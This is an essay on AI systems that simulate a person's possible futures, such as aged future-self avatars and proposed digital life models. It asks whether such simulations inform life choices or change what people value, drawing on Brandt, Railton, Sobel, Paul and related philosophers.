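# AI simulations of a person's possible futures and their effect on what the person wants

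## What AI simulations of possible futures are and how they can alter a choice

A simulated future is an AI system's personalised account of how someone's life might go if they took a particular option. For example, a 24-year-old who cannot decide whether to become a doctor or an engineer might open a web page and talk to a simulation of herself at 54, after thirty years in medicine. The simulation has her voice and her face, with wrinkles and grey hair added. She then talks to a second simulation of herself at 54, who went into engineering. This form of simulated future, in which the user talks to an older version of themselves, is called a future-self avatar.

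By the end she may lean towards the other career, perhaps because she has learned something about medicine or engineering, or because she has come to care about different things without noticing. Developers of such systems, psychologists who study decisions and philosophers who write about hard choices disagree over which of these happens and how much it matters. The question is difficult partly because the two cases look alike from outside, since in both she said "doctor" before the conversation and "engineer" after it.

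### How the systems work

*Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, December 2025) describes one such system, which the researchers built at the MIT Media Lab with partners elsewhere. The user names an important choice for the coming year that they are unsure about and types in two options, such as applying to law school or applying to medical school. They then state which option they are leaning towards, and the researchers measure any later change of mind against that answer.

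The user then completes a life-story questionnaire about their philosophy of life and the professional achievements, family life, finances and way of living they hope to have in thirty years. Each question comes with a sample answer. Because the questions are more about hopes than circumstances, the simulated life is built largely from what the user already wants.

The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 then turns the decision and the answers into "future memories", which are first-person recollections by an older version of the user who took one of the options thirty years earlier. A template supplies phrases that connect the older self to the younger one, such as a memory of wondering, at the user's age, whether the choice was right. Each set of memories covers three kinds of well-being. Evaluative passages assess achievements and money, such as fifteen published papers, tenure and financial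 security. Affective passages describe how ordinary days feel, such as having coffee on the porch with a partner. Eudaimonic passages (from the Greek word for flourishing) describe meaning and purpose, such as the satisfaction of teaching.

All of these lives turn out well. Poonsiriwong and colleagues wanted users to see the best realistic version of each path without suggesting that one was better than another, and they encourage users to treat the results as aids to imagination, not prophecies. Science News reported in *Struggling with a hard life choice?* that they also wanted to protect users, because imagining negative futures can increase mental distress. By contrast, the philosopher Ruth Chang is developing a chatbot whose exercises take hours, and one of them has the user work through how the options might turn out for better or for worse.

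The MIT user uploads a photograph and a recording of themselves reading a standard paragraph. Google's image model Nano Banana ages the face by thirty years. LivePortrait, an animation tool, then produces one clip of the older face listening and another of it talking, and software from ElevenLabs clones the voice. The clothing and background suit the path, so the doctor appears in a lab coat with a clinic behind her.

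The avatar opens the conversation with a scripted greeting, introducing itself as the user from thirty years in the future. The user can then ask aloud about anything, including work, relationships and regrets. Claude composes replies from the future memories, and the user hears them in their own cloned voice. After twenty seconds of silence, the user hears a reassuring line inviting them to go on. Users with more than one avatar decide which to meet first, and everyone talks for at least seven minutes in total. Afterwards, they state again which option they choose.

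One version of the system adds a third avatar for an option the user never mentioned. Claude identifies what the user's two options have in common and uses the questionnaire to devise an alternative. Someone torn between medicine and engineering who has written about a passion for teaching might meet an avatar who is a bioengineering professor.

Many of these parts come from an earlier project by the same laboratory, *Future You* (Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues, 2024), which let people aged 18 to 30 exchange text messages with a single simulated version of themselves at 60. An older model, GPT-3.5, wrote the messages, and the profile picture was an aged photograph of the user. The system already used a future memory, generated from a prompt that presented the user as successful in the career they had hoped for and included the low points, turning points and dreams they had reported.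 A user who wanted to teach biology in Boston would hear from a retired biology teacher who recalled helping a struggling student pass the class. The project aimed to reduce anxiety and strengthen future self-continuity, the sense of connection between a person's present and future selves. It didn't let users compare options, because it simulated only the future they had described.

*Possible You*, a 2025 career-exploration system by Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues, generates six possible selves for the user, each with a portrait and a first-person story. Three are based on careers the user names and three on patterns the model infers from their other answers. In the researchers' example, an 18-year-old names astronaut, video game designer and travel writer, and mentions a love of cooking and exploring new cities. The system adds chef, urban planner and science educator. The stories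 describe the hardest part of each job as well as the best, and they draw on outside data, including figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, so they are based partly on facts beyond the user's hopes and the model's general knowledge.

*What if I Were?* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute that gives the user an illustrated story instead of a conversation. The user describes a person (possibly an alternative version of themselves), a place, a time and a situation. A language model writes an episode from that person's life in the first person, including sights, moods and passing thoughts, then condenses it into short scene descriptions from which it makes pictures. Lee and colleagues call the result "synthetic lived experience". They presented sample stories but had not yet tried the system on users.

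### How many people ask AI about life decisions

These are research systems. Many more people take such decisions to a general chatbot, which can describe a possible future without an aged face or cloned voice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) provides the best first-hand figure. Anthropic randomly sampled one million conversations with its chatbot Claude from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. Roughly 6% of these, some 38,000 conversations, were requests for personal guidance, counted only if people asked what they specifically should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job or move halfway across the world. Careers accounted for 26% of the requests, or about one in every 65 conversations in the filtered sample, just behind health and wellness at 27%.

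The reported share for ChatGPT is much higher, about 15%, but the evidence is weaker. The number comes from an internal OpenAI document that an employee gave to *The New York Times*. Faisal (2026) summarises the newspaper's article of 29 November 2026 in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*. Nearly half of the life-advice conversations were about relationships and other interpersonal problems. OpenAI has not published the document, and its category of life advice may well be wider than Anthropic's, so the gap between 15% and 6% is weak evidence of how the two products differ.

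Some services go beyond advice and generate whole plans. In June 2026 the Chinese AI service Qwen launched an agent that turns a student's university entrance score, ranking and preferences into a list of courses to apply for. According to *AI 能生成一百种人生，却不能多给你一条退路* (wiwi, 2026), a commentary on such tools, the agent generated 15 million plans in five days.

Usage figures don't measure the effect of the advice, and Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind. A South Korean survey comes a little closer. In August 2026, a recruitment service questioned 1,110 young job seekers. According to 김 (2026), in *사람보다 네가 더 좋아"…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대*, 70% had confided in a generative AI, and 76% of those had at some point acted on its advice. But these are self-reports, and acting on advice could mean anything from rewriting a CV to changing career.

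### Informing and preference change

The woman choosing between medicine and engineering probably wants each career at least partly for what she thinks it will bring. A preference for an option is derived when it rests on beliefs about what the option will lead to. A basic preference concerns what a person cares about for its own sake, and it shows in how they would rank outcomes whose facts are settled.

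Informing someone means changing their choice by improving their beliefs about the options, the outcomes or how the outcomes would feel. This can reverse a derived preference without changing any basic preference. Preference change is a change in the basic preferences themselves.

A simple model makes the distinction exact. Suppose a person values an option a as follows:

V(a) = Σₛ p(s|a) Σₖ wₖ xₖ(s)

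Here s is a possible outcome, and p(s|a) is its probability if the person takes option a. Each k is a criterion, such as money or meaning. The score xₖ(s) is how well the outcome does on that criterion, and the weight wₖ is how much the criterion matters to the person. To find the value of an option, one multiplies each outcome's scores by the weights, adds up the results for that outcome, and averages these totals across outcomes, weighted by probability. The person then takes the option with the highest value.

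A simulation can change four parts of this calculation. It can change p, the probabilities. If the doctor avatar describes running her own clinic by forty, the listener may come to think such a career is more likely than she did before. It can change x, the scores, by telling her what doctors earn or giving her a sense of an ordinary working morning. It can change w, the weights. An older self who speaks movingly about purpose for ten minutes may lead her to care more about meaning, even if she hears nothing new about either career. It can also change the list of options, as the bioengineering professor does.

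Only a change in w is a change of preference. Changes in p and x are changes of belief, and they count as informing only when the new beliefs are better than the old. Systems that show only happy endings can fail this test. One successful simulated life is poor evidence of how often medicine leads to success, and even poorer evidence when the model was instructed to write only successes. A listener who raises her estimate because of it has been misled, although her basic preferences are unchanged. Learning of a new option also counts as informing, provided the option is really open to her.

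An illustrative example shows how easily the two can differ. Assume that each career leads to one certain outcome, so probabilities can be ignored. Option A scores 8 on money and 4 on meaning, and option B scores 5 and 7. The woman weights money at 0.6 and meaning at 0.4. Option A is then worth 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.4, and option B is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 7 = 5.8, so she chooses A. After a simulation, she switches to B. The table shows two ways this could have happened, and adds another choice between two outcomes whose scores she has to take as given.

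| | Value of A | Value of B | Option chosen | Choice between stipulated outcomes (8, 4) and (5, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the simulation | 6.4 | 5.8 | A | (8, 4) |
| She learns that A's money score is really 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.8 | B | (8, 4) |
| Her weights become 0.4 for money and 0.6 for meaning | 5.6 | 6.2 | B | (5, 7) |

She switches from A to B in both cases. The stipulated outcomes distinguish the cases because her beliefs about the real careers don't affect her choice between them. If she has only learned that A pays less than she thought, she would still choose an outcome that truly scored 8 and 4, and she regrets that A is not like that. If her weights have changed, she now chooses the outcome with more meaning even when the extra money is guaranteed.

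Suppose the simulation introduces a new career, C, that scores 7 on money and 6 on meaning. With her original weights, C is worth 6.6, which is more than A's 6.4. She changes her plans even though her beliefs about A and B haven't changed, and neither has what she cares about.

When the test is used on real people, the stipulation has to cover how an outcome would feel as well as its outward facts. Someone who has learned that a high salary would please her less than she expected might turn down a guaranteed high salary even though her basic preferences haven't changed. The criteria also have to be things the person values for their own sake. Most people want money for what it buys, so a lower weight on money may reflect a new belief about how much security or freedom it brings. The example treats money as a basic concern only to keep the arithmetic short.

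A test with a single pair of outcomes can also miss smaller shifts in preference. With these scores, the woman's choice between the stipulated outcomes changes only if her weight on money falls below 0.5. Suppose it falls from 0.6 to 0.55 and she also learns that A's money score is 7.2. Neither change alone would move her from A, but together they put B ahead by 5.9 to 5.76. She would still pick (8, 4) from the stipulated pair, so the test would miss the change in her weights. Several pairs with different trade-offs between money and meaning would measure the weights more precisely. Repeating them some weeks later would show whether a shift had outlasted the mood of the conversation.

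Poonsiriwong and colleagues recorded which option participants favoured before and after the session, along with their confidence, their sense of agency and how conflicted they felt about the decision. The avatars changed some participants' choices. But the researchers did not separately measure what participants believed about each path or how much weight they gave to what it offered, so a participant who switched from favouring medicine to favouring engineering could belong in either of the last two rows of the table.

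## The view that simulations inform a choice

Someone considering a career in medicine can look up what doctors earn, ask a cousin who went to medical school and try to imagine herself on a hospital ward. Supporters of simulated futures think each of these ways of gathering information has a weakness that a good simulation could correct. If they are right, someone who changes her mind after using a simulation may simply have learned more about her options.

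The ethicists and philosophers Register, Porsdam Mann and colleagues make the most developed case for this view in *Digital Life Models and Transformative Choices* (2026). They describe a "digital life model", which nobody has built but which they consider possible in principle. It would help people make what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative choices, such as becoming a parent or emigrating. A person cannot know beforehand what such an experience will be like, and it may change what they value most.

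### What a digital life model would contain

The system would centre on an AI simulation of the user's mind. Developers would train it on personal data to capture the user's attitudes, values and personality. Register and colleagues are encouraged by experiments in which language models reproduced individuals' survey answers fairly accurately. A world model would simulate the user's surroundings by combining general knowledge, such as how people's values tend to shift after certain experiences, with the user's own circumstances. A person considering parenthood might enter facts about their relationship, home, career options and local services.

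A forecasting engine would then run the simulated person through the simulated world many times, with the person and the world changing each other. A simulated doctor who burned out might move to part-time work, which would reduce her income and perhaps her ambitions. Register and colleagues suggest a Monte Carlo method, which repeats a calculation with different random draws to see how often each result occurs. Each choice might produce hundreds of simulated lives. Statistics Canada's LifePaths model already does something similar for whole populations of invented people, and policymakers use such models to evaluate possible policies.

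The share of lives that end in a given outcome is the model's estimate of its likelihood. Register and colleagues give no formula for the expected subjective value of an option, but the weighted model of choice needs only a small change. If the engine runs N lives that start from option a, and life i ends in outcome sᵢ, the estimated value of the option is the average value of those lives:

V(a) ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ wₖ xₖ(sᵢ)

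Suppose the woman choosing between medicine and engineering weights money at 0.6 and meaning at 0.4, and every simulated engineering career is worth 6.5 to her. The engine also runs 100 lives in medicine. In the lives where she settles into a practice, she comes to weight money at 0.3 and meaning at 0.7. In the others, her weights don't change.

| Outcome of choosing medicine | Lives out of 100 | Scores for money and meaning | Value by her present weights | Value by the weights she would have then |
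|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled practice | 60 | 6, 9 | 7.2 | 8.1 |
| Exhausting hospital post | 25 | 7, 3 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Leaves medicine | 15 | 4, 5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Average | | | 6.33 | 6.87 |

Engineering is slightly better by her present weights, at 6.5 against 6.33 for medicine, but medicine is better, at 6.87, by the weights she would have in each life. An avatar who described only the settled practice would suggest a value of 7.2 for medicine, which would make it the better choice even by her present weights. Much of the benefit of a digital life model would therefore come from including the forty lives that such an avatar leaves out.

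The figures would be less exact than they look. With a hundred runs, the 60% would usually be within about ten percentage points of the figure that endless runs would give, and 400 runs would halve that margin. More runs would not correct for a world model that was wrong about medicine. The scores are also hard to obtain. One method predicts them from ratings that similar people gave on a seven-point scale, but *AI-assisted rational decision-making* points out that the steps between ratings may be unequal and people may understand the labels differently.

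### Why such a model might improve a choice

Register and colleagues hold choices to two standards. A choice is rational if it has the highest expected value for the person. Following Paul, they call a choice authentic if the person acts on reasons whose importance they can grasp from their own point of view. Someone who has a child only because surveys found that similar people enjoyed parenthood might choose rationally without choosing authentically.

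Surveys describe averages, and a cousin who went to medical school may have wanted different things from life. A digital life model would give likelihoods for the individual user, which should make her choice more rational. To make the choice more authentic, the model would present each simulated life as a story told by the older self who lived it. The stories could compare unfamiliar experiences with ones she remembers. Register and colleagues accept that a choice based on such a story would fall short of Paul's standard, because the story is still a simulation. They claim only that it might come closer than a choice based on unaided imagination or other people's reports.

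The system would group similar lives and present a few of them, so the user wouldn't have to read hundreds of stories. Each life would come with a range of likelihoods and an explanation of how it relates to what the user values now. The avatars that Poonsiriwong and colleagues built instead show the user one successful life for each option.

The two averages in the table raise a further problem, which Register and colleagues call self-alienation. The woman may see no reason to aim for a life that only her future self would prefer. In their own example, someone may have good evidence that a cult's members are happy, and that he would be too, yet reject the cult because its values are incompatible with his own. They contrast him with a person who has treatment-resistant depression and is considering a carefully controlled psychedelic experience, for whom the benefits may outweigh the risk.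 In both cases, they ask whether the person can now recognise the future values as a legitimate development of who they already are. They think a story told from inside the future life would help the person answer.

Their argument has a weakness where it relies on research suggesting that people who vividly imagine a future self feel closer to it. They count this in favour of simulation because it makes the future self's values easier to endorse, but a well-told story could also make someone feel closer to the cult member. If a tool makes every change of values feel more acceptable, the user learns little from finding a particular change acceptable.

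### What its supporters concede

Small differences early in a life can have large effects later, and Register and colleagues doubt that any model could foresee an adult-onset illness such as schizophrenia or the effects of a profound spiritual experience. People can also decide how to respond to events, and a forecast may itself change what they do, since some will conform to it and others will rebel. Forecasts about relationships are especially weak because the outcome depends on two people, and a prediction that a couple will quarrel may affect how each partner interprets the other. Register and colleagues would use the model to identify likely sources of strain in a relationship, not to accept or reject a partner.

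Register and colleagues also worry that fluent stories could make wrong or biased information more persuasive, and that a commercial system might nudge users towards choices that serve its owner. Models trained on mainstream data may favour conventional careers and families. Users may treat a forecast as inevitable and stop deliberating. Register and colleagues therefore want the system to stress its uncertainty, leave trade-offs to the user and point out where the user's decisions could change the path. They would start with careers and education, where the data are better and the risks more manageable.

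Their main defence is that ordinary deliberation about such choices is already very uncertain, so a model could help without being highly accurate. This is reasonable, but it requires a way to check whether the model is any better. They compare the model to a weather forecast. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain has not failed if the day stays dry, because the test is how often it rains across many such forecasts. But a weather service can check each forecast the next day, while a thirty-year career forecast takes thirty years to check, and even then nobody sees how the rejected career would have gone. Developers would have to follow many users for decades to learn whether outcomes given a 60% chance happened about 60% of the time.

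### The older ideal of a fully informed person

Decades earlier, the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, whom Register and colleagues do not cite, described what a perfect version of such a tool would do. Both held that what is good for a person is what they would want if they were fully and vividly informed, a view known as a full-information theory. The theory starts from the fact that people often want things that do them no good. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible.

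In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt proposed a test that he called cognitive psychotherapy, which a person can do without a therapist. The person repeatedly calls to mind the facts relevant to a desire, as vividly as possible and at times when thinking about them can affect the desire. Brandt defined a rational desire as one that survives this process. For example, a man who grew up poor may crave far more money than he can use. If he keeps picturing what more money would and would not do for him, the craving may weaken, much as a child's fear of dogs weakens through repeated contact with gentle ones.

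This man's preferences may change so that he no longer cares about money for its own sake. On Brandt's view that is an improvement, because the old craving could not survive knowledge of the facts. A supporter of simulation who follows Brandt can accept that simulations change people's basic preferences and still defend some of the changes, but only those that the facts caused. Brandt excluded other influences, including evaluative language, rewards, another person's prestige and artificially induced moods.

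Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, instead imagined an adviser, A+, who is an idealized version of an actual person, A. A+ has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, and he reasons flawlessly about how to achieve his ends. What is good for A depends on what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to take A's place. This can differ from what A+ wants for himself. For example, A+ doesn't want more information, since he already has it all, but he may well want A to look for some.

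Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a better-informed version of Lonnie, knows this and also knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find clear fluids, but would still want him to want them. According to Railton, the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and situation, which Lonnie-Plus's wish reflects but does not create.

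Another philosopher, David Enoch, asked why anyone who bases a person's good on desires should prefer informed desires to actual ones. People repair a watch so that it shows the correct time, but they would have no reason to repair it if the watch itself determined the time. Sobel replies that a desire can rest on a correct or incorrect idea of what an option would be like. Someone who pictures an option wrongly wants the option they imagine and, in a sense, doesn't want the real one. This is probably the best philosophical argument for simulation. If the woman wants to be a doctor because she imagines dramatic rescues, an accurate preview of ordinary clinics would help her find out whether she wants to practice medicine.

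A life simulator would put both proposals into practice by confronting people with vivid facts, as Brandt wanted, and letting them consult a better-informed version of themselves, as Railton imagined. Current avatars fall well short of either. The ones Poonsiriwong and colleagues built leave out the failures that Brandt's test would require a person to consider. They also speak in a clone of the user's voice and talk about how satisfying life has been, and Brandt would have excluded at least the evaluative language. An avatar that portrays the user after thirty years in medicine also lacks the knowledge of all the options that Railton's adviser has. A digital life model would come closer because it would draw on simulated lives for every option, including the bad ones.

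### Tone and vividness

David Velleman, in *Brandt's Definition of 'Good'* (1988), objected that the same fact can be represented in many ways, and that how it is represented affects what people want. Suppose a woman who wants to be a doctor would work sixty night shifts a year. A simulator could give her that number, show her an empty corridor at four in the morning, or have her older self describe a patient who survived because she was on duty. All three could be accurate. But the number might leave her wish to be a doctor unchanged, while the picture weakens it and the story strengthens it. In that case, there may be no single answer to what she would want if vividly informed.

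Making both the picture and the story more vivid does not solve the problem, since they could still incline her toward opposite choices. It is also unclear what vividness contributes to knowledge. *Two kinds of imaginative vividness* (2021) describes the philosopher Amy Kind's argument that nobody knows how a lack of vividness makes imagination inferior to perception and memory, and that philosophers should therefore stop relying on the idea of vividness.

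Sobel's account of informed desire suggests a reply to Velleman, that a presentation should be accurate and only as vivid as accuracy requires. If a doctor has hundreds of routine mornings for every dramatic rescue, a story that spends ten minutes on the rescue and one sentence on the mornings gives a false impression of the job, even if every detail is true. This standard excludes many presentations but probably leaves more than one. Railton's theory is compatible with some of the remaining disagreement because he allows that several alternatives may be equally good for a person. If fair presentations lead the woman to different choices, perhaps neither career is better for her.

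A designer could present the same facts in more than one tone, for example as a plain summary and as a story, and check whether the user's preference stays the same. If it changes, the system should tell her. It should also present all her options in the same way, because a moving story about medicine beside a table of figures about engineering would favour one of them before she had compared any facts. A cheerful tone for every option would be a poor compromise, because it would most distort the lives with the most problems.

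### Order

Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the full-information approach is unworkable because people can judge some lives only by experiencing them, and experiencing one life can change how they would experience another. In his example, an adviser who has had many kisses can't find out what a kiss would be like for someone who has never kissed anyone. If the adviser lives through a person's possible lives in sequence, the earlier lives affect how the adviser experiences the later ones, so no order is neutral.

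The adviser might instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. On the forum LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author who posts as crazy88 set out Sobel's objections to this. Suddenly remembering a life from a very different point of view may be unlike having lived it, so the adviser could still misjudge that life. The process might also drive the adviser insane. An adviser used to perfection might also decide that the ordinary person was so limited that they would be better off dead.

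Muehlhauser and crazy88 consider how an advanced AI could learn what people value. They reply that a method for discovering what is good for a person doesn't have to define it. A method can be useful even if it sometimes fails, whereas a definition has to be right in every case. They suggest simulating several versions of the person, each developed along a different path, and letting them vote and bargain like a parliament. No version has to live every life, so none has to forget anything. They concede that each version might misjudge the lives it has not lived, and that someone would have to decide which versions get a vote.

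In *Against utilitarianism*, a reconstruction of Sobel's argument, the blogger gwern similarly writes that the argument assumes the adviser must never make a mistake, and that most of the difficulties become tolerable without this assumption. The post also discusses a 2006 thesis in which Stephen Campbell proposed comparing lives in pairs, with a points system to deal with ties and inconsistent rankings. Campbell thought the results could be accurate without being perfectly precise, as they are when people compare flavours of ice cream. Sobel himself wrote in 2009 that informed-desire theories remained the most plausible account of well-being, despite his own and others' objections.

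These replies apply better to the simulated people than to the user. A digital life model could start every simulated life from the same point and run them side by side, so that no life affected another, but the user would still hear about them one after another. In the system that Poonsiriwong and colleagues built, users choose which avatar to meet first. Someone who starts with her favourite may then judge the other careers by its standard.

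Sobel's later paper describes how a careful taste test handles this. The testers vary the order of the flavours, cleanse the taster's palate between them and make sure the taster is equally hungry each time. The test can be double-blind, so that the people running it cannot steer the result. A simulator could likewise randomise the order and leave a break between avatars. But randomising mainly helps researchers, because order effects tend to cancel out over many users, while each user still gets one order. A second session in reverse order would give her a useful check, although she would already have met both avatars. In 1986 Railton suggested that a person could approach full information through many small corrections of belief, but he called the assumption that their order makes no difference "a big 'if'".

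### The adviser's point of view

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati questioned whether the adviser would still speak for the original person. In a review of the article, Norlin (1995) explains the objection with the example of a woman who freely tells her friends their faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how this makes them feel, and may then want her to be kinder. But if the woman lacks empathy, the adviser's wish may mean nothing to her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of himself would want it.

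Rosati also doubted that such an adviser could exist. To compare a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of stubborn insensitivity, the adviser would have to appreciate each as the person living it would, and each requires a particular kind of person. Choosing between lives differs from choosing between licorice and peach ice cream because living a life can change a person's tastes, while eating licorice does not. An adviser who could become whatever kind of person each life required might have no stable personality on which to base a preference.

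Norlin answers that Rosati shows only that the adviser is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible. He also points out that her objections apply to theories that require the person to know everything about their options, but not to theories that require only everything the person is capable of knowing. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that personal ideals are part of what motivates someone now. If the blunt woman already hopes to become kinder, her adviser can appeal to that hope.

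Railton's wording also gives some protection, since the adviser has to consider what to want in A's position. But Railton admits that the adviser may be unable to set aside his own desires completely, and that giving someone all this information may disturb the very desires it is supposed to reveal. He concludes that his theory needs a "perturbation theory", an account of how measuring changes the result.

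The same difficulty arises with a simulated older self who has spent thirty years in medicine. If she says it was all worth it, she is judging by values that medicine helped to form. The younger woman needs to know which of her values the simulation has changed, and how that life measures up to the values she holds now. If she cares about evenings with her family, the avatar should tell her how many a doctor gets before saying that the older self came to miss them less. The order, warmth and detail of the conversation should all depend on what the user cares about now, including the kind of person she hopes to become.

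Norlin's more modest standard suits a real tool better than Railton's does, because a simulator would only have to help the user understand what she can understand. But the standard excludes whatever she cannot understand until she has lived it, which Paul considers central to a transformative choice.

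## The view that no simulation can settle a life-changing choice

A digital life model could in principle run thousands of lives for each option and describe the failures as fairly as the successes. L. A. Paul and Ruth Chang give reasons to think that some choices would still be unsettled. Paul argues that a person can learn part of what she needs to know only by living the life she is considering. Chang argues that in some hard choices a person could know everything relevant and still find that neither option is better.

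### What a prospective parent cannot know

In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) considers a woman who has the health, money and partner she would need to have a child, and is deciding whether to have one. Paul argues that neither choice is rational if she makes it the way most people would recommend, which is to imagine what being a parent would be like for her, compare it with life without children, and choose the life she expects to value more.

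Paul borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who has lived since birth in a black-and-white room. She knows every scientific fact about colour, but she learns what seeing red is like only when she leaves the room and sees something red. Before then, she can't tell whether the experience will delight or frighten her, or how intense it will be. Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative, meaning that a person must have it to know what it is like. She thinks having a first child is another example, since even looking after nieces and nephews does not resemble it closely enough.

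Having a child is often personally transformative too, meaning it changes a person's core preferences. Someone who loved going out at night may come to prefer evenings at home with her family. Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, uses the term "transformative experience" only for experiences that change a person in both ways, and suggests that emigrating, joining the military or becoming a lawyer can do so. Tasting Vegemite for the first time teaches people something new but rarely changes what they care about.

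When an outcome is epistemically transformative, the weighted model of choice requires a score that the woman has no basis for choosing: how parenthood would feel to her. Suppose a life without children is worth 6 to her in all, and everything about having a child apart from that experience is worth 5. If the experience could add anything from −10 to 10, having a child is worth between −5 and 15, and she can't say whether a value above or below 6 is more likely. Decision theory allows rough estimates, but Paul thinks the woman cannot determine the value of the experience "with any degree of accuracy at all".

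Rules for choosing without probabilities don't help either. The maximin rule, for example, selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad, so she would have to know how bad the worst outcomes are. Knowing only that parenthood might be "wonderful" or "awful" is not enough, and a lucky guess would not make her choice rational.

If a choice will change what a person wants, she also has to decide whether to weigh its outcomes by her old preferences or her new ones. Edna Ullmann-Margalit raised this problem in *Big Decisions* (2006), an essay on choices that abruptly alter a person's core beliefs and desires. Someone deciding whether to become a parent would still face it even if she knew exactly how parenthood would feel.

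### What other parents can tell her

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, reply that a person can estimate how good an experience would be without knowing what it is like. Most people don't know what torture is like, but they know enough to avoid it. In another of their examples, a funfair attraction called the Mystery Closet gives visitors an experience that almost none of them has had before. Entry is free, and thousands of people have tried it and all say they greatly valued it. A new visitor therefore has excellent evidence that she would value it too.

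Less uniform evidence can also support an estimate. If half the people who try durian, a pungent fruit, quite like the taste and half find it slightly nauseating, Mary can give each reaction a 50% chance and decide whether to try it. She can also reason from similar experiences or watch how people behave, just as anyone can see that a dog bounding along a beach is happy without knowing what it is like to be a dog. A kindergarten teacher who enjoys caring for children and doesn't mind the unpleasant tasks has some evidence about how he would find parenthood.

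Dougherty and colleagues add that Paul's argument would rule out far too much. Accepting a first date might eventually lead to parenthood, so by Paul's reasoning, a person who could not assign a value to parenthood could not rationally accept or decline the date. They think the real difficulty with major decisions is that the evidence is often sparse or conflicting, as it is for many ordinary forecasts.

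Research on parenthood fits this description. *Arguing with the Vampire* (Bloom, 2019) reviews some of it through an imaginary conversation between the psychologist and a vampire who wants him to become a vampire too. In one study, about 900 employed women rated being with their children as less enjoyable than watching television or preparing food. But other research finds that parents see more meaning in their lives than non-parents do. In a comparison of 22 countries, parents in Norway and Hungary were happier than childless couples, while the United States had the largest drop in happiness. The vampire suggests finding "the best data on just people like you", with attention to what those people value. A digital life model would aim to provide almost exactly that kind of data.

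Paul objects that relying on such data separates a person from her own values. In her example, Sally has always thought a child would make her happy, but she decides against having one because the data suggest she would be better off without. Paul finds this bizarre, because Sally ignores what she wants in order to be rational. Bloom also quotes Paul's remark that such data show only how having a child is associated, on average, with other people's happiness.

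Bloom's vampire answers that Sally would be foolish to refuse antibiotics just because all the evidence for them came from other people. Dougherty and colleagues argue that Paul confuses aiming to satisfy one's own preferences with imagining an experience to find out whether it would satisfy them. Authenticity may require a person to aim to satisfy her own preferences, but she can use other people's reports to do so.

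These replies succeed against the claim that a prospective parent can assign no value to parenthood. Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, accepts that expert advice can give people information about values that they cannot get for themselves, but she thinks it doesn't give them an understanding of what they are choosing. An expert might tell a blind man that green will be his favourite colour if he gains his sight, but he still won't know what green is like. Similarly, a woman who expects to give up part of her career for a child may want to know what she would get in return, and she can't learn that from a forecast of her happiness.

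Paul also points out that the people giving the testimony have already changed. Vampires say they love being vampires, but perhaps only because the bite altered what they want. She writes that people who have had a frontal lobotomy seem very content, and that this is no reason to have one. She therefore treats a transformative choice as a choice about who to become. Someone can rationally have a child because she wants to discover that life and who she would be in it, or decline because she wants to remain who she is.

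The lobotomy example is weaker than it seems, because a lobotomy can damage the abilities a person would use to judge how her life was going. Parents can usually still remember their earlier lives and compare, so their reports deserve more weight. But even clear-headed reports would not settle the choice for Bloom's narrator. He believes it is wrong to treat people as food, so he has good reason not to become someone who believes otherwise, however happy he would be.

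Paul is sceptical that art or imagination can teach someone what an experience is like. Novels and documentaries inform people and help them to sympathise, but she thinks an "epistemic wall" separates observing an experience from having it. A Vietnam veteran would probably resist the suggestion that someone knew what the war was like from seeing a graphic film about it. A simulated future differs from survey data because it describes a life from the inside. By Paul's standard, though, a user who listens to an avatar describe parenthood is still an observer, even if the avatar speaks in the user's own voice.

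### A digital twin that becomes a parent

Daniel Villiger, a philosopher at the University of Zurich, applies Paul's argument to AI in *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (March 2026). He assumes the AI has no biases and draws correct conclusions from any relevant data, so his objections do not depend on the faults of present systems. He raises several obstacles, each time supposing that developers have overcome the one before.

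A system that predicts how much the user will value parenthood needs data on how much other people valued it. But the values in decision theory have no natural zero or unit, so one person's number can't be compared directly with another's. Temperature scales are similar, and converting between them takes two fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water. If a mother's 0 and 100 corresponded to the user's 10 and 60, the mother's score of 70 for parenthood would be 10 + 0.5 × 70 = 45 for the user. Villiger doubts that such fixed points exist between people. Ratings in ordinary words avoid the conversion, but they are imprecise.

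Some decisions don't need this precision, as the Mystery Closet shows. Some testimony also avoids the problem because the speaker compares two outcomes on her own scale, as when a mother says that raising her daughter meant more to her than her promotion. The lack of a common scale matters most when the options are close and the user needs to know how much better one is.

The system might instead infer preferences from behaviour, as a streaming service does from what its subscribers watch. Villiger replies that people who choose to have a child don't know beforehand how much they will value having one, so their choices reveal little about that value.

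Even if the system can predict values, Villiger asks whether they would be the user's own. He considers a proposed tool, the personalised patient preference predictor, which would use data such as emails and social media posts to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want. A version for prospective parents might count how many baby videos a woman watches. To predict her values from that count, the system needs a generalisation drawn from other people, such as that those who watch more baby videos value parenthood more. Her own data only help the system choose which people to compare her with.

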